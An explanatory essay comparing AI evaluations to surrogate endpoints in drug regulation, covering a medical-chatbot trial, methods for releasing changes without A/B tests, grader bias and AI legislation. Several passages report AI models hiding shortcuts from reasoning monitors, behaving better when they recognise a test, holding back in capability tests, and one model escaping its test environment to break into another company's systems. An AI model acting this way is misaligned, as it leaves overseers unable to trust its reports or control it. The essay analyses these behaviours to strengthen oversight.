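MedQA is a standard benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on MedQA questions than participants did when using the same models. In some of these comparisons, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

The investigators also tried a common shortcut, using another language model to play the patient. They gave these simulated patients the same scenarios and told them to use plain language and no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were a better guide than the exam, but a developer who relied on them would have wrongly expected chatbot users to beat the control group's 47.0%.

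A score can be too high and still be useful, however. If every model's users scored 60 points below its exam result, the exam would rank models correctly and developers could subtract 60. Developers would need many models to test whether higher exam scores go with better results for users, which is the AI version of a trial-level association. The Oxford trial had only three models, so although it firmly shows that exam scores overstate how well people do with a chatbot, it provides much less evidence about that association.

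HDL cholesterol is a closer medical comparison than the heart drugs, because raising it with evacetrapib did not benefit patients. Similarly, the models' excellent exam results in the Oxford trial did not improve what people decided to do. The trial does not show that making a model better at exams makes it worse for users, because nobody compared an earlier version of a model with a later, higher-scoring one. Salisbury (2026) makes a similar comparison in *AI medical chatbots*, to drugs that work in a test tube but fail in people.

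Some criticisms of the trial are fair. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the scores the models got "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the prompts. The investigators also tested the models without the instructions that companies add to their chatbots to guide a conversation. Good instructions might have led the models to ask more questions.

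The participants also weren't ill themselves but were reading about an invented patient's symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe it better or much worse. Choosing correctly for an invented patient is itself a surrogate for what sick people do and whether they recover, though a much closer one than an exam score.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The models in the trial were among the best available in late 2024, and they named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole case, so lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. Newer models have more medical knowledge and reason better, but they would help mainly through better questions and advice that is harder to misread.

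*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) argues that most tests start after somebody has turned a patient's scattered complaints into an orderly case. It proposes test conversations that begin with incomplete, misspelled and harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger only later, so that testers can see whether a model asks the right questions before giving advice.

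Recent results suggest that models still do this poorly. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models each interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the physicians needed 40% fewer turns. The study tested interviewing skill on hard cases and involved no real patients, so its results can't be compared directly with the Oxford figures.

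Trained users can get much more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Of the students with a model, 85.3% correctly diagnosed one rare disease of the blood vessels, and none of the others did. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognise a plausible answer, which probably explains much of the contrast with the Oxford participants.

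Even with trained users, better diagnoses on paper may not help patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a large trial in Kenya that measured treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which is much closer to a true endpoint. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a large reduction in failures or a slight increase. The investigators found no sign of harm and concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

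Studies of patients who use AI themselves are more hopeful but less rigorous. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a single-hospital study, funded by Google's parent company, in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one under the preset safety criteria, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100, and without a comparison group the study can't show whether the chatbot helped. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study in which patients who used an AI platform built for assessing symptoms became less uncertain and used care more appropriately. A specialised tool may avoid some of the problems of a general chatbot, which leaves the user to decide what to mention.

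None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with current models and untrained users, so they do not show that the gap has closed. The gap may well have narrowed, but higher exam scores would not be good evidence of that.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

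The nearest medical case is sodium fluoride, which raised bone density but probably made bone of a given density weaker. In Google's run, the penalty reduced the model's admissions and also changed what their absence meant. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes Google's safety documents as reporting that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run. A developer who counted only admissions would have thought the model was becoming more honest in its work, when it was probably taking more shortcuts.

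## What surrogate rules would require of AI evaluation

Developers change chatbots far more often than companies change drugs. They rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions, connect it to new sources of information or replace the underlying model. A/B testing every change takes time and exposes users to any harm the changes cause. Many teams therefore try a change on a fixed set of tasks first, often with a second language model grading the results. If the score rises enough, they may be tempted to release the change without testing it on users.

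Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when it would be safe to release a change to an AI product based on its evaluation score, without an A/B test. Schultzberg, of Spotify, borrows the method that Buyse and Molenberghs developed for surrogate endpoints and treats each past change as a trial that had an effect on the evaluation score and an effect on users. The evaluation can replace an A/B test only if, across many comparable changes, those that raised the score more also benefited users more.

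### Why agreement with people is not enough

Schultzberg distinguishes four levels at which an evaluation can be valid:

| Level | What investigators compare |
|---|---|
| Output | The grader's verdict and a person's verdict on the same answer |
| Cross-system | A benchmark's ranking of different models and people's ranking of them |
| Unit | The surrogate and the outcome for the same user, within one experiment |
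| Trial | Each change's effect on the evaluation and its effect on users, across many changes |

Companies usually check proxy scores at the output level or the cross-system level, but a decision to release a change depends on evidence at the trial level. Suppose a grader agrees with human readers on 95% of a support chatbot's replies, and a change makes the replies more thorough. The grader scores the new replies higher, and the readers prefer them too, but customers give up halfway through them and phone the company. The grader was therefore wrong about the change, even though its scores matched the readers' judgement of the replies.

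Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's key condition in every experiment can be useless for judging the next change. Schultzberg proves this with an example in which every change raises the surrogate by one or two points and affects users only through the surrogate. A higher surrogate value helps users in half of the changes and harms them in the other half, whatever the size of the gain. Knowing only how far the surrogate rose therefore gives no better than an even chance of guessing whether users benefited.

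### How large a gain is large enough

Schultzberg's main example, with invented figures, is a customer support chatbot. The grader checks whether sample replies solve the customer's problem within company policy. The outcome is the resolution rate, the share of customers who need neither a human agent nor a second contact within seven days. On average, past changes raised the evaluation score by 0.5 points (standard deviation 2) and the resolution rate by 0.05 points (standard deviation 0.3). The trial-level R² is 0.6, about as high as for progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer.

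If a new change gains x points on the evaluation, and the evaluation has a standard error of 1 point, the predicted effect on the resolution rate is

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

percentage points. The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22. A change that gains 2 points should therefore raise the resolution rate by 0.19 points, but there is still a 19% chance that it lowers it. To bring that chance down to 10%, the change must gain at least 2.94 points. This is the evaluation's surrogate threshold effect. By the same reasoning, the company can drop a change that loses more than about 3 points. Everything in between needs an A/B test.

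The threshold depends heavily on how well past gains on the evaluation predicted gains for users. With a 10% risk limit, the results are:

| Trial-level R² | Gain needed for release | Released without an A/B test | Dropped without one | Sent to an A/B test | Share of untested releases that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 4.9% |
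| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% | 3.0% |

Few drug surrogates have an R² as high as 0.9, and even with an AI evaluation that good, more than half of all changes would still have to be tested on users.

### What can go wrong with the records

A company has to estimate the R² from noisy measurements of its own past changes. In the example, simply comparing the measured effects would give an R² of about 0.24 instead of 0.6, because chance errors in both measurements make the relationship look weaker. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known amount of noise, but the correction needs a lot of data. In simulations with a 5% risk limit, companies with records of 100 changes exceeded the limit 20% of the time, and companies with 400 did so 6% of the time.

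Mixing different kinds of change can make a worthless evaluation look excellent. Suppose new models raise both the evaluation score and the outcome for users by about 3 points, and cost-cutting changes lower both by about 3. Within each group, the effects on score and outcome are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The combined records then show an R² of 0.81. That figure reflects only the gap between new models and cost cuts, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two new models. Comparing benchmarks across very different models is the extreme case of this mistake.

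A company's records are also misleading if it ran A/B tests only on changes that had already scored well. In one of Schultzberg's examples, such records give an estimated R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6.

A hidden subgroup is harder to guard against. In another simulation, one change in five belonged to an unrecognised type whose evaluation gains were only weakly linked to the outcome for users. The estimated R² was about right, but 26% of the released changes did harm, although the limit was 10%. Torcetrapib was a hidden exception of this kind among drugs that lower LDL.

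### A grader that treats two versions differently

Automated graders make mistakes. If the error rate is the same for the old and new versions, the mistakes shrink every measured gain by the same proportion but do no other damage. But a grader whose accuracy differs between versions can make the worse version score higher.

Suppose the old version of an AI system answers 63% of questions well and the new version 65%. The grader passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. It also passes 5% of bad answers from either version. The old version then scores 58.55% and the new one 58.30%, so the score falls by 0.25 points even though the new version is 2 points better.

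That mistake loses the company a good change, but the opposite mistake harms users. Suppose the new version is 2 points worse than the old one, 63% against 65%, but its bad answers are so fluent that the grader passes 10% of them. The new version then appears 0.15 points better. Adding more questions would only make this wrong result more precise. Schultzberg cites evidence that language models favour text they wrote, so the risk is greatest when the grader and the new version are the same model.

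People can measure this bias by grading a sample of answers from both versions. Without such a sample, the result may be almost useless. If the company knows only that the grader's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between versions, an observed loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a news site that tested alternative headlines on its readers. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 experiments, each comparing two headlines for the same article. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

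The R² was 0.023. At a 10% risk limit, a new headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to qualify for release under this method, so none of the 183 did. Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so noise does not explain the result.

This result shows that the method can lead to no approvals when the evidence is poor. It is weak evidence about AI evaluations in general, because the changes were to headlines, and the grader scored clarity while readers decided whether to click. A vague headline may attract more clicks because it leaves out the point.

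Clicks are also a poor measure of whether readers were glad they read the article. The whole approach has this problem, because Schultzberg's outcome is whatever a company measures in its A/B tests, such as revenue, engagement or resolved cases. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 did well in its A/B test, so an evaluation that perfectly predicted the results of such tests would have approved it too. The method can show that one measure predicts another, but someone still has to choose an outcome that matters.

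### Random audits after release

Once a company releases changes based on evaluation scores alone, it stops learning how those changes affect users. It still runs A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but the results may look normal even when the high-scoring changes harm users.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, true evaluation gains beyond 2 points made outcomes worse for users, as could happen if developers learned to satisfy the grader. The company released about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them did harm, although the promised limit was 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs.

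The remedy is to choose some releases at random and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison. When the simulated company audited 40% of its releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, with a median delay of 3.5 periods. Harmful releases after the change fell from 59 to 23 per run.

These audits serve the same purpose as confirmatory trials but avoid some of the faults of accelerated approval. They start on the day of release, so a company can't postpone them while sales continue. The company audits releases chosen at random, so it can't pick the ones it feels sure about.

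### Checking each new version directly

Records of past changes can't reveal a new kind of harm. Landesberg and Narayan (*Causal Judge Evaluation*, 2025) propose a check that relies less on past records. They use a small set of expensive, trusted judgements to convert a cheap grader's scores into estimates of true quality. For each new system, they collect a few more trusted judgements and test whether the converted scores are still right on average. If they aren't, the developer must redo the conversion or stop reporting a quality score for that system.

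A test of this method used 4,961 questions that people had put to chatbots, with answers from five systems. With trusted judgements for only 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the usual cost. In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals from uncorrected scores never contained the true value. One of the systems gave deliberately unhelpful answers, and the check detected that the grader overrated it.

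However, the trusted judge in this test was GPT-5, so the result shows that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, but not that either can stand in for users. A deliberately unhelpful system is also an easy case. A check on the average can miss harm that is rare or confined to one group. If 0.5% of conversations involve a dangerous plan, a sample of 250 answers will include only one or two of them on average.

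As a similar safeguard for online experiments, Chen recommends measuring the real outcome in a random subset of users and using it to correct the surrogate's errors. The correction is valid even if the surrogate is poor, though it then adds little precision. It is also less reliable when events are rare. In a sample of 30,000 users who seldom bought anything, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time.

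### Applying the regulator's demands

A regulator who treated AI evaluations as surrogates would first ask developers to state which outcome a score stands in for, and for what kind of change to the system. For example, a developer might claim that when it rewords a support chatbot's instructions, a grader's score can stand in for problems resolved within a week. That claim is specific enough to test, unlike the claim that a benchmark shows a model is safe.

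Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give a way to match evidence to such statements. They borrow five questions from psychological testing:

- Content validity: does the test cover the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: does it predict a known outcome?
- Construct validity: does it measure the ability it is supposed to measure?
- External validity: does the result hold in other settings?
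- Consequential validity: what happens when people rely on it?

The further a conclusion goes beyond the test, the more evidence a developer needs. For example, a high score on GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, is good evidence that a model can answer questions of that type, weaker evidence that it can answer open-ended ones, and very weak evidence of general reasoning ability.

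This framework covers more than Schultzberg's, including whether the outcome is the right one. But it does not separate the cross-system level from the trial level. A benchmark that predicts which of ten models users will prefer has some criterion validity, but it may not predict whether the next change to one of those models will help.

The regulator would therefore also ask for evidence from many past changes of the same kind, including those that failed. Companies keep these records private, so the regulator would need the power to demand them. It could then publish a table of accepted evaluations, as the FDA does for surrogates, but also list the number of changes and the R² supporting each one.

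Developers would have to look for harm beyond the average user's experience. They would examine rare, dangerous conversations separately, have people grade answers from both versions, and check for harm to people who never used the system. They would then run random audits that include outcomes that take weeks or months to appear. Before release, the regulator would also set the conditions for withdrawing the system. OpenAI restored its earlier model in about a day, but nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded.

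### What European and American law provides

The European Union's AI Act already contains some of these elements, and American legislators proposed others in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

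| Demand | EU AI Act | American bills |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | A stated purpose for high-risk systems; a description of intended tasks for general-purpose models | Aimed at advanced models as a whole |
| Evidence that scores predict outcomes | No requirement for evidence across past changes | Would depend on the standards or methods adopted later |
| Search for harm | Adversarial testing and risk assessment for the most capable models | Tests by government evaluators (SAFE AI) or independent organisations (MONITOR, FRONTIER) |
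| Follow-up | Reports of serious incidents; monitoring of high-risk systems once those rules apply | Developers liable for unintended actions against third parties (SAFE AI) |
| Power to withdraw | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Power to block dangerous models; emergency orders to halt them (SAFE AI) |

These laws and proposals do more to settle who tests a model and who can stop it than to require evidence that a good test result predicts safe use. The main lesson of the drug cases is that such evidence is needed. Without it, a licensing system could approve models on unvalidated scores, much as the FDA approved several drugs for muscular dystrophy on small increases in dystrophin.

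Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the AI Act also lists benchmarks among the signs that a model poses a systemic risk and needs stricter oversight. This use has no close parallel in drug approval, because the developer would gain from a low score, while a drug company wants its surrogate to improve. A regulator would need to check that the developer had seriously tried to bring out the model's full abilities.

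Another weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost at once. In the meantime, the government has improvised. Rep. Lieu's office reports that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Lieu is a sponsor of a separate bill that would require a guaranteed way to shut models down. The White House has also told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

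### Where AI systems are easier to test than drugs

Drug researchers rarely have enough trials to estimate a trial-level association well. The review of checkpoint inhibitors, for instance, covered 24 trials. Upworthy's archive alone contains 32,487 experiments, and a large AI company can test hundreds of changes a year, each on randomly chosen users.

A chatbot's large number of users also makes rare harms easier to detect. Suppose a change doubles the rate of seriously harmful replies from 1 to 2 in 10,000. An A/B test would need about 235,000 conversations in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this. No drug company could afford a trial of that size, but a chatbot with 500 million weekly conversations handles that many in about ten minutes. Somebody would still have to recognise the harmful replies. At one conversation a minute, one person would need about four working years to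 read all 470,000 conversations, which is expensive but affordable for a large company.

AI companies can also stop an experiment and return users to the old version within hours. This can't undo the harm to a user who has already acted on dangerous advice, just as stopping a drug can't undo a stroke, but it limits how many people the change affects.

### Where AI systems are harder to test

Tests often look different from ordinary use, and a language model, unlike a drug, may respond to the difference. Some models have written in their reasoning that they suspected a test. Suppose an old version misbehaves in 2% of cases, both in tests and in ordinary use. A new version misbehaves in 3% of ordinary cases, but it recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, so it misbehaves in only 1.5% of tests and looks safer than the old version. Random audits of real conversations avoid this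 problem because they involve no artificial test, but they can't be used for abilities too dangerous to test on the public, such as help with making a biological weapon.

Developers can also tune a model to the test by adjusting it repeatedly until its score rises. Even when they aren't trying to game the test, repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. In Schultzberg's example, a change that does nothing for users has a 4.7% chance of reaching the 2.94-point threshold. If a team tries 20 such changes and their scores vary independently, there is a 62% chance that at least one will reach it. Developers should therefore record every attempt and keep a separate set of tasks, never used in training, for the final decision.

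Products also change quickly, so a study that follows users for a year may report on a model the company has already retired. Its results would then be useful mainly as evidence about the kind of change it studied, which is another reason to keep records across many changes.

The hardest difference from medicine is that a confirmatory trial of an AI system cannot use catastrophes as its endpoint. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in its July 2026 version, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Waiting for such events would defeat the purpose of the trial, and their absence proves little. A system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have about a 90% chance of going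 ten years without one.

Regulators can't estimate a trial-level association without observed catastrophes, so they have to rely on surrogates they can't fully validate. Some of these are much closer to the outcome than a benchmark score is. Lieu's office describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An incident like that is direct evidence that a model can get past its controls. But a fall in reported incidents would be weaker evidence of safety, because models might have become better at avoiding detection.

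Dangerous-capability tests are lopsided in the same way. If a model helps testers build a working cyberattack, they have observed the dangerous capability directly. A failed attempt doesn't rule the capability out, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or the model may have held back. A regulator can reasonably block a release because of a bad result, but should ask for more evidence than a good result before allowing the release.

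### Why imperfect evaluations are still worth using

AI systems are still worth evaluating, because even an evaluation with an R² of 0.6 is much better than guessing. In Schultzberg's example, 43% of all proposed changes would make things worse for users. If the company released every change with any gain on the evaluation, about 23% of its releases would do harm. With the 2.94-point threshold, that share falls to 4.9%, and the released changes raise the resolution rate by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 0.05 for all proposed changes.

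An evaluation can also be useful without replacing an A/B test. It can weed out bad changes before any user sees them, and the only loss from a mistake at that stage is a missed improvement. Even a weak surrogate can help a team decide which of fifty ideas to test first. Drug companies use biomarkers this way to choose compounds for larger trials, and the failures of encainide and torcetrapib don't discredit that use.

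Benchmarks have had some success too. Salaudeen and colleagues cite evidence that new training methods that improve scores on several benchmarks also tend to do well on new tasks. This is a kind of trial-level association, although the outcome is performance on another task and not a benefit to a person.

The rules should be stricter when a mistake could do more harm. A company that rewords a shopping assistant's greeting can reasonably rely on a calibrated grader and occasional audits. A company that plans to release a new model giving medical advice to millions of people should first run a randomised trial that measures what users do. No such trial is possible for models that might help cause a catastrophe, so developers need safeguards that would work even if the evaluation were wrong, such as limits on what the model can access and a tested way to shut it down.
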